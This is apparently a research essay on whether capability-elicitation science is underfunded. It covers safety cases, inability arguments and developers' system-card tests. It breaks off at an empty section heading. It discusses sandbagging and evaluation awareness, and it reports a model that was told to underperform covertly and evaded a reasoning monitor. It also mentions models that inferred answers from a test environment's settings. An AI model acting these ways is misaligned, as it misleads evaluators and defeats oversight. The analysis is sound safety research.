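# Is capability elicitation science underinvested relative to other alignment agendas?

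## What capability elicitation is and what "underinvested" means

Capability elicitation is finding the most that an AI model can do on a given task. A tester writes better prompts, gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, allows it more computing time or trains it further, and records the best performance. This matters for safety because developers have often defended releasing a model by claiming that it cannot do some dangerous thing, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. That claim is only as reliable as the effort to find the ability, because a dangerous model can get the same score as a harmless one if the effort is poor.

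Elicitation competes for money and researchers with other safety research, including interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and the wider field of alignment, which aims to make models act as their developers intend. There is some reason to suspect that elicitation gets too little. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, has warned that capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

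OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 is a clear example of the defence in use. The company published the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anybody could download them and train them further. Testing only the released version would have missed what an attacker could turn it into. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, as an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars might. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues write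 that their results contributed to the decision to release, but concede that they may not have reached the model's full capability because their training data was small and their tools were simple.

### One model, several scores

A set of hacking puzzles illustrates the point about effort. In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the solver must find a hidden string of text. In one puzzle, the solver gets a public key and an encrypted file and must break the encryption three times over. A model given this as a bare prompt, with no way to run a program, can describe an attack but will struggle to carry it out.

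In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with more than a bare prompt. They put an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, inside software that let it run commands and read the results for up to 20 rounds. On 36 puzzles from a high-school competition, the model solved 58% in a single attempt, leaving about 15 unsolved. About seven remained unsolved with ten attempts at each puzzle, and slightly fewer when the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure.

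Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by training it further on 33 runs in which it had solved other puzzles from the same competition. After five passes through this data, the new version beat the original whether it had one attempt or many. Ten passes worked less well because the model's answers became more alike, so extra attempts helped less. Across all the methods, the best improvement for under $36 of computing was more than 40% over the starting score.

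This model was trained only on its own successful hacks, so it presumably had most of the ability already when it scored 58%. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test found and what the model could do with better methods or more effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, concludes that a capability claim applies only to one testing set-up if it omits the elicitation conditions.

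The gap is not always wide. When Wallace and colleagues tried three further methods on gpt-oss in cybersecurity, none added more than four percentage points. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found mixed results when it varied how many tokens (word-sized pieces of text) a model could use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes one model that could reliably finish hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes with a small token limit, and tasks that take about four hours with a limit twenty times larger. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. A single score doesn't show whether it was still rising, so a tester has to run the model with more tokens to find out.

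### Capability and tendency

A capability evaluation concerns what a model can do, not what it tends to do, and a poorly designed test mixes them up. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored roughly 20%. After Wallace and colleagues trained away the refusals and added training in biology, the model scored above the expert baseline. The zero accurately measured the model's tendency, but reading it as a measure of capability would have been badly wrong.

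Whether a model's capability or its tendency to refuse matters depends on who will have the weights. An attacker who has them can remove the tendency to refuse, so the developer of an open-weight model needs to know what the model is capable of. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the tendency to refuse offers some protection, although users may still find prompts that get around it.

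Capability measurements can also be spoiled by sandbagging, a model's tendency to underperform deliberately on a test. A model might do this if it recognised that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Ordinary under-elicitation comes from a tester's lack of skill or budget, and more of either will reduce it. To counter sandbagging, the tester needs methods that work even when the model does not cooperate.

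### Three kinds of work under one name

People in the field use the word "evals" for at least three activities, so a funder who treats them as one will misjudge how much is invested in each.

The most visible kind of work is testing new models. Before a release, staff at the developer or an outside evaluator run existing tests on the model and judge whether the results are worrying. The work is repetitive and urgent, and every new model creates more of it.

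Building benchmarks means writing the tests. For the gpt-oss study, OpenAI had experts with doctorates write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online. The experts then introduced errors for a model to diagnose. After quality checks, 52 procedures remained, with three questions each. Twelve other experts answered a subset of the questions to give a human baseline. A benchmark like this loses its value once models score near the top.

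Elicitation science is research on how well elicitation methods work, how far they fall short and when to trust their results. In a typical experiment, the researchers already know what the model can do. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability behind a password and then compared techniques for recovering it. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could tell when a technique had failed, which someone testing an ordinary new model can't do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to catch them. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance every time. This is encouraging, though the first team had planted the sandbagging, and a model that learned to sandbag on its own might resist training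 better. Other work studies everyday sources of error. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), for instance, ran five models on the same tasks in three different scaffolds, the software that organises a model's steps and tools, to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

The distinction matters because more of one activity does not make up for a lack of another. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives an example from a benchmark of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its Claude models, while METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same subset of tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Still, two organisations had already run the benchmark, so neither a new benchmark nor more testing would obviously have settled which score to believe.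 The missing information was how good each elicitation effort had been.

Rules that require good elicitation depend on the same knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the European Union's code of practice commits developers who sign it to "state-of-the-art" elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do. That standard can only be as demanding as the state of the art. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

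The categories overlap somewhat. Wallace and colleagues ran tests, built a benchmark and compared elicitation methods in one paper, and anyone counting spending has to decide how to classify papers like this.

### Where the evidence goes: safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and companies in nuclear power and aviation already rely on safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that the developer bears the burden of proof. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

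*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories and explains them with the example of showing that a robber will not steal a diamond.

- In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk. The developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting. Capability evaluations supply the evidence, and elicitation science supplies the grounds for trusting it.
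- In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. The developer relies on safeguards, such as monitoring, misuse filters and limits on access. The evidence comes from research on those safeguards, including attempts by hired attackers ("red teams") to get past them.
- In an alignment argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able but firmly committed to obeying the law. Interpretability and other alignment research supply the evidence that the model would not cause the harm.
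- In a deference argument, the owner hires a security firm and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. The manager here is an AI adviser. Alignment research has to show that the adviser is honest, and tests of its judgement have to show that it is competent.

The agendas match the families less closely than the list suggests. A control argument includes the claim that the model cannot defeat the safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues structure that claim like an inability argument, so it needs elicitation too. One of their routes to an alignment argument is to show that a model lacks the abilities it would need to fake good behaviour, which is also a finding about capability. Interpretability appears among both their control arguments and their alignment arguments. Money spent on elicitation therefore also supports arguments outside the inability family. How much it supports them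 depends on what elicitation can establish, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* and similar work examine.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the families roughly in the order above as models improved. They rated capability evaluations as evidence that could be strong but would scale poorly to more capable models, because a model that could do half of all paid mental work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. In 2024 AISI held that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, but that much more capable models might need a different kind of argument. Better elicitation can therefore change safety decisions only for a limited period.

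### What "underinvested" means

An agenda is underinvested when one more dollar or researcher would do more good there than in competing agendas. The size of its current budget cannot establish this, because the claim is about marginal returns.

Suppose that each doubling of an agenda's budget does the same amount of additional good. The total good then grows as *a* × ln(*x*), where *x* is the budget and *a* is proportional to the good each doubling does, and the next dollar adds *a*/*x*. Suppose also, for illustration, that elicitation science has one tenth of interpretability's budget. The next dollar then does more good in elicitation science only if its *a* is more than a tenth of interpretability's. A smaller budget lowers this threshold, but we can't infer *a* from it. If few decisions depend on elicitation, existing methods already elicit nearly all of a model's capabilities, or new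 results will arrive too late to be useful, then *a* may be so small that a tiny budget is right.

A budget can also look small because companies are already paying for some of the work, since they want to get the most out of their models for commercial reasons. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding, and found that most of them improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Product teams will keep inventing such techniques without grants. But they have much less reason to find out how far a test for bioweapons knowledge understates what a model can do, so commercial work covers only part of what a safety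 funder might pay for.

The value of better elicitation also depends on whether anybody acts on the results. Stein-Perlman does not expect companies' test results to change their safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If that is right, better elicitation is worth little to a funder, however large the gap is. The gpt-oss release is some evidence against this view because the developer said that tests contributed to its decision, but that does not show that a worse result would have reversed it.

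There is little direct evidence about what the next grant would achieve. Some comes from *Evals projects I'd like to see*, in which a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's call for evaluation proposals reported many strong applications to build benchmarks, but "lots of low-hanging fruit" in the science of evaluations and in giving outside testers secure access to models. However, this is one person's impression of one funding round. It also covers evaluation science in general rather than elicitation specifically, and the grantmaker was most excited about access.

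Settling the question requires five judgements, and their order matters because an early negative answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Which safety decisions rest on claims about what a model cannot do, whether in an inability argument or inside a control argument?
2. How much capability do present methods miss, and would better methods find it?
3. How much money and how many people does the work already have, including work that companies do for their own reasons?
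4. How long will the payoff window stay open, compared with the time that new research needs?
5. Given those answers, would the next dollar do more good in elicitation than in interpretability or another alignment agenda?

The answers may differ for running tests, building benchmarks and elicitation science, so each of the three needs its own verdict.

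## What an inability argument needs from elicitation

When a model solves a task, its tester learns that it can do at least that much. An inability argument needs an upper limit on what the model could do, and a failed attempt doesn't supply one because the next attempt might succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a model's capabilities, though it allows that very good testers could, in principle, bound what human attackers would get out of an existing model. Josh Clymer is somewhat more hopeful in a post for Redwood Research, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, which works out what would have to be true for a test result to serve as an upper bound and treats whether it is true as a matter for experiment.

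### From a score to a bound

Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a numerical upper limit on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluation takes four steps. One of Clymer's examples is a model that writes code for a company and might insert backdoors, hidden flaws that let an attacker in later.

1. Specify a risk metric. The developer decides what to bound, in this case a quantity proportional to the number of backdoors that the model inserts over the whole deployment.
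2. Construct a proxy task. The developer can't safely find out by letting the model loose on real code, so researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor watches.
3. Elicit. A red team prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks and looks for the best performance it can get.
4. Extrapolate. The researchers use statistics and game theory to turn the results on the proxy task into a cautious estimate for the real deployment.

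A mistake at any step invalidates the bound, and elicitation science mainly addresses the third step. If the programming problems are nothing like the company's real code, even perfect elicitation will measure the wrong ability. People who build benchmarks and study threats need to fix that problem.

In the third step, a tester has to decide which failures to count. METR (2024) advises testers to use a separate set of development tasks to improve their prompts, tools and training. On the final test, they may correct "spurious" failures, which have little to do with the model's ability, but they must count the real ones. If testers tuned their methods on the test tasks, they would not know how well those methods worked on similar tasks.

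### Bounding the users and bounding the model

Clymer separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper bound on what a person could get from the model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do if conditions in deployment brought out behaviour that the test did not. In both cases the developer replaces something it cannot observe with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. Human attackers are replaced by a red team, and the deployed model by a version that behaves as badly as the developer can make it behave.

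For human attackers, the bound depends on comparing labour and skill. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the terrorists who might act alone and be more skilled too. The developer has to specify which attackers it means and show that its testers are at least as good. *Safety Cases* makes this comparison an explicit premise of the standard inability argument, but in practice a developer may leave it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this criterion because it had promised intensive elicitation without justifying why its effort would match that of attackers.

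Counting staff doesn't help when the concern is risk from the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system acting on its own might use capabilities that no human tester found. Testers therefore have to bring out everything the model would do in deployment, including things it has reason to hide. Clymer gives two arguments a developer could make that the testers have done this, one for each of the common elicitation methods.

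### Prompting a model trained only to be helpful

A "helpful-only" model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It is convenient because testers can use the same version to check for many dangerous capabilities. To argue that prompting it brings out its full ability, a developer has to defend three claims.

- The developer has listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform. Clymer's list includes sandbagging, an aversion to harm that survives training, and a habit of imitating people. A model with this last habit, when asked to fool a detector, might write what a person would write instead of working out the best method.
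- Helpful-only training has removed most of these behaviours. This is plausible for behaviours that appear across many tasks. If a model balks at dangerous work in general, the developer can add some dangerous tasks to the training and train the reluctance away.
- Any behaviours that remain are unlikely. Sandbagging is the difficult case here, because a model could confine it to a few strategically important tasks that the training never touched.

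The argument depends mostly on the last claim. A developer could support it by showing that the model cannot come up with sandbagging as a strategy. Clymer thought that models at the time were barely on the edge of being able to do this, but a developer has to show the inability again for every new model, and that gets harder as models improve. The developer could also check whether the model's scores follow the trend set by earlier models, but many capabilities improve unpredictably, so a break in the trend may be weak evidence of sandbagging.

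The case for inability is also stronger if the model passes easy problems and fails hard ones, as a model that isn't sandbagging should. Testers can use this check only where they know how well a model should perform. Clymer asks how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal computations to fool a detector that reads them, and has no answer, so testers might not notice if a model sandbagged on that task.

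Testers have one advantage against sandbagging. A model that sandbags on a few tasks produces an odd pattern of scores, and one that sandbags on many must keep doing so while all its engineers train it to be more useful.

### Fine-tuning on the dangerous task

A developer that cannot rule out sandbagging can try to train it away. Testers fine-tune the model on one set of dangerous tasks and measure it on another. The result bounds the model's capability only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, since otherwise the training has nothing to correct. The training must then remove the underperformance, which requires that worse work gets a worse training score and that the model changes in response. Clymer describes several ways this can go wrong.

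The testers may have too few tasks. If they draw the training and test sets at random from a large pool, sandbagging will probably appear in both sets or in neither. But suppose they have only ten tasks, one of which tests whether the model can collude with other AI systems, and they put five in each set. If the model sandbags only on collusion, there is an even chance that the collusion task ends up in the test set. In that case, the model is never trained on a task it sandbags, and its low score on collusion looks like inability.

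The training tasks may also differ from the test tasks, sometimes on purpose. Training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Clymer suspects, for example, that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appeared in its prompt. Testers who want to know what a model could already do may therefore train it on different tasks from those in the test, but a model could then sandbag only on the test.

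Long tasks create a subtler mismatch between training and testing, because the model continues text a person wrote when it trains on demonstrations but continues its own text during the test. A model that recognises its own writing could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still underperform on the test. Clymer suggests inserting human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict whose text comes next.

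Elicitation can also fall short when graders cannot recognise better work. If people grade the model's output or write the demonstrations, training pushes the model towards what those people can judge or do. They can partly compensate by taking more time, such as a week to check what an agent produced in five minutes. But a model may have different strengths from a person without being better overall. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to work like people might make them worse. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives a similar example from physics. If a model is best at solving problems by simulation and the demonstrations contain only exact derivations, fine-tuning will steer it away from its best method. Barnett and Thiergart also note that there are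 no demonstrations to train on for kinds of attack that nobody has discovered.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of copying demonstrations, avoids some of this. It fails if the model deliberately avoids its best strategies, because training can only reward strategies the model tries. Clymer thinks testers could often deal with this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it. Clymer is less concerned about "gradient hacking", in which a model interferes with its own training, than about more ordinary problems such as costly demonstrations.

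A few examples may be enough to teach a model not to sandbag, because the rule is simple, much as a few examples are enough to remove refusals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that a single demonstration restored full performance, which is consistent with this view. But the researchers knew what full performance looked like, so the result is weaker evidence for cases where graders don't.

### How much of a cyber safety case depends on elicitation

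These claims are only one part of a complete safety case. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and AISI set out a full inability argument for hacking. Their main claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and they break it down until each part is specific enough to check against evidence.

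The scenario worked out in full concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to attack critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The main sub-claims are as follows.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Depends on elicitation? |
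|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring after release, with plans to revise the case or take the model offline | No |
| The chosen scenarios cover the known kinds of attack | Expert risk modelling | No |
| The test tasks and score thresholds correspond to real attacks | Experiments with people, expert judgement | No |
| The test set-ups reflect how attackers would use the model | Expert judgement | Partly |
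| The model scored below the threshold | Test results, independent review | Yes |
| Testers tried as hard as the attacker could | Records of the elicitation, fine-tuning, a watch on public leaderboards for new methods | Yes |
| The model did not sandbag | Fine-tuning, trends across model sizes | Yes |
| Nothing else caused under-elicitation | None (an assumption) | Yes |

The fourth row depends on elicitation partly because an attacker might build an agent around the model instead of just chatting with it, and the agent could be more capable. Better elicitation would not strengthen the first three rows, and a flaw in any of them could make the case fail. Goemans and colleagues say that the lack of reliable experiments with people makes an inability case less credible. A funder who wants stronger inability arguments could therefore fund other work besides elicitation science.

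Under the sixth row, how hard testers must elicit depends on the attacker. Limited effort is enough for a weak attacker, but a well-resourced state might spend years and between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation. It might also fine-tune the model on a secret database of software vulnerabilities that no tester has. This makes one of the template's shortcuts risky. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that fails those is unlikely to help with anything harder. But if testers elicit only as hard as an analyst with $1,000 could, they learn little from the failure about what a state could get from the same model. The shortcut is safe only if they elicit as hard as the strongest attacker they want to rule out could.

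Clymer's list makes the assumption in the last row look doubtful. A model that imitates people when it could do better is not sandbagging, and its testers may have worked as hard as any attacker. This matters little for misuse, since an attacker of equal skill would run into the same problem, but it could matter a good deal for a model acting on its own.

### A worked example

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary of the same work, recommends less confidence in an inability argument as scores approach the threshold. Suppose, for example, that a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks. Apprentices with only internet search solve 50% of them, so the developer sets the threshold at 50%. The developer also wants a safety margin of 15 percentage points, so it claims inability only if the model's score plus the margin is below the threshold. The model solves 30%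 of the tasks, which brings the total to 45%, so the developer can claim inability.

Let *S* be the measured score, *G* the elicitation gap and *T* the threshold. The developer's conclusion is true only if *S* + *G* < *T*. If the score is 30% and the threshold is 50%, a gap of 20 points is enough to make the conclusion false. With that gap, the model could solve two-thirds more tasks than the testers saw. A relative improvement of 40%, about what Wei and colleagues achieved for under $36, would raise the score to only 42% and leave the conclusion standing. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with 5% success at a limit of two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The same 25-point rise would take the invented model to 55%, above the threshold.

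AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. If each doubling adds five points in the invented case, we can convert the gap that would overturn the conclusion into a token budget.

| Measured score | Gap that overturns the conclusion | Increase in token budget that closes it | Passes with a 15-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points | 256 times | Yes |
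| 30% | 20 points | 16 times | Yes |
| 45% | 5 points | 2 times | No |

Suppose the testers had stopped at two million tokens. A sixteenfold margin would extend that to 32 million, but AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million cost about $10 each on average, so the analyst with $1,000 could afford around a hundred of them. In this example, a margin that looked generous doesn't cover even a weak attacker, although the testers could have found that out cheaply by raising the limit themselves.

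The margin also has to cover more than elicitation. With only 100 tasks, a score of 30% is uncertain by about nine points either way due to chance. If the same 15-point margin has to cover that too, six points are left for everything else. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that covers the most advanced models, says a safety margin must take into account under-elicitation, improvements after the test, and safeguards that stop working, among other things. It lets the developer choose the size of the margin but requires a justification.

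With a margin of 25 points, the invented model fails even if its true ability is only 32%, and the developer has to delay the release or add safeguards that may be unnecessary. The developer lacks a well-founded limit on *G*. If research showed that a given set of methods rarely misses more than ten points on tasks like these, the developer could defend a smaller margin, but if it showed that they often miss 30, the developer would have to give up the inability argument for this model. More testing with the same methods cannot settle which is true, unless the gap comes from something testers can increase, such as the token limit.

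### Effort after release

The obvious objection is that nobody can test a model as thoroughly before release as users will afterwards. A small team has a few weeks, and the Commission's chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Users then have years, and some will keep what they find to themselves. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws in a benchmark, then 71% in a single attempt after other researchers built better scaffolding. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

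One reply is that testers can have advantages users lack. A developer can give them the helpful-only model, let them fine-tune it and pay for far more computing than a typical attacker could afford. Testers also don't have to outdo all users combined, because most users aren't trying to cause harm and those who are don't work as one team. The public does pool its efforts by publishing new methods, but Clymer points out that testers can read the same publications as a lone terrorist.

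The developer can also repeat the tests. Clymer concedes that no red team can substitute for the entire research community over the whole life of a model, and proposes treating the deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions hardly change. When better scaffolding or training methods appear, the developer reruns the evaluation and responds if the model has become dangerous. The safety margin then has to last only until the next round. METR (2024) suggests making it large enough to cover the improvements the developer might make in that time, and those outsiders might make if they stole the weights.

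Both replies depend on the developer keeping the weights private. If an attacker steals them, or the developer publishes them, the testers lose much of their advantage and the developer can't withdraw the model. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that experts thought determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. For an open-weight release such as gpt-oss, the bound set at release has to hold against every elicitation method invented later, so the developer needs either a very low score or a forecast of how elicitation will improve.

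So the replies are fairly strong when the model stays on secure servers and the attackers are individuals or small groups. They are weaker when the attackers are states. They barely apply to a model that might act on its own, because the testers' advantages are over outsiders, and such a model could do serious harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally.

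## Checking which arguments carry safety decisions today

The difficulty of making good inability arguments matters to a funder only if developers still depend on them. Much of the case for elicitation research assumes that they do, which was close to true in 2024. OpenAI had published its rules for dangerous capabilities in December 2023, when, as it recalled in August 2026, its models were nowhere near the levels the rules describe. A release needed little more than evidence that this was still so. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped relying on inability for the best-known biological risk during 2025, and for hacking in 2026. They now release their strongest models mainly because they trust their safeguards. Inability arguments still matter at higher thresholds of danger, in automated AI research and within arguments about sabotage.

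Identifying the arguments behind safety decisions takes some interpretation, because developers rarely publish a safety case as such. They publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models. The reason for considering a release acceptable can be a single sentence in two hundred pages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of its newest model, gives the reason unusually directly, stating that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, "which allows us to make it available to all users".

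| Domain | What the latest releases rest on | When inability stopped being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, known weapons | Safeguards | May 2025 (Anthropic), July 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Biology, new weapons | Inability, with the same safeguards behind it | Not yet |
| Cybersecurity | Safeguards and restricted access | April 2026 (Anthropic); September 2026 for OpenAI's "Critical" level, earlier for "High" |
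| Automated AI research | Inability (Anthropic), safeguards (OpenAI) | November 2026 (OpenAI only) |
| Scheming or sabotage | Alignment and monitoring, with inability as a sub-claim | Google DeepMind still argued from inability alone in 2025 |

### Biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include misuse filters and stricter security for the weights. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do so. Two months later, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat its new browsing and programming agent as "High" in biology and chemistry.

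Once a developer presumes that a model is dangerous, weak elicitation can't make the release unsafe, because no part of the safety claim depends on a low score. OpenAI's current tests for the "High" level illustrate this. On one set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly, against an expert baseline of 80%. The model had refused many of the questions, so OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%. That would be a poor way to measure ability, but the error is on the safe side. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the model scored above the threshold on three of four such tests, and the company is considering retiring two of those three because models may have saturated them.

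Developers still use the inability argument, but now for a higher level of capability. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model is past CB-1 but short of CB-2. OpenAI's counterpart to CB-2 is "Critical", which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI based its claim that GPT-6 Astra is below Critical on four tests of biological prediction.

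| What the model had to predict | Best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a viral shell package correctly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in a virus of bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

All four scores fall below their thresholds, and outside researchers supplied unpublished data for the last three tests, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. The thresholds are less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and for three of the four it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. The model comes closest to the threshold on the first test. Anthropic uses a test of the same skill for CB-2, so a flaw in how that skill is tested would weaken both companies' claims.

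A fifth result is odd because GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on an older test where the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI then dropped the test, partly because some versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from the name of a setting in the test's software environment. But a leak like that would raise a score rather than lower it. A drop in a stronger model is the kind of broken trend that Clymer suggested watching for as a sign of sandbagging, though this one may well have an innocent cause.

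OpenAI also checked whether it would notice sandbagging. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model monitored its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When testers also told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught under 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The model was following instructions, and nothing in the result suggests that it sandbags unprompted. Still, the claim about "Critical" biology depends on the model having tried, and OpenAI has said that one of its main ways of checking this is probably unreliable.

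An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias companies towards finding that a model has "not crossed" a threshold. That is plausible where crossing it would disadvantage the company. But the article also reports that Anthropic applied protections for both biological thresholds to Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model met only the first. If the claim that the model falls short of CB-2, the second threshold, is wrong, those protections would still provide some defence. Better elicitation is therefore worth less here than it would be if safety depended on that claim alone.

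Outside biology testing has also begun to matter more for checking safeguards than for measuring capability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its November release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in capability and no distinct jump. The most consequential finding was that an early variant, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

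### Cybersecurity

Anthropic stopped relying on its models' inability in this domain in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive work. According to *Section 1* of an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic set the limit because of the model's hacking ability, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds, did not require it. Anthropic had changed the policy two months earlier. According to *Section 2* of the same summary, it now puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk.

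By June, Anthropic was ready to offer a model of this class to everybody. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concedes that without safeguards the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". A weaker model therefore answers queries on some topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is a straightforward control argument, which starts from the premise that the model has dangerous capabilities.

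OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" in cybersecurity when it announced in August that it could not rule out "Critical" for its next model. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to be rated "Critical". A model is "Critical" if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating in November.

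The tests behind the rating show what elicitation does when a developer is trying to establish that a model has a capability. OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with source code, web access and up to 64 copies of the model as assistants. The experts could supervise for safety but couldn't offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

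Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI in closed environments without internet access, got different results. The model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest suite, including some that required previously unknown flaws. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier, and Irregular recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of two elicitation efforts. Still, a developer that had seen only Irregular's results could have made a reasonable case that the model was below "Critical".

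Once OpenAI had seen the working attacks, its decision depended on whether anyone could get past the safeguards, and it no longer needed an upper limit on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's leadership decided to launch because it judged the safeguards sufficient, on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. At first, the company gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions.

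Anthropic's August risk report leaves cyber risk out of its core threat models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card at length, finds this odd. He understands the reason, that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with cyber risk in practice (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). So in the domain where its models are most plainly dangerous, Anthropic relies on safeguards that its formal risk argument barely covers, and research on elicitation would not fix that.

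### Automated AI research

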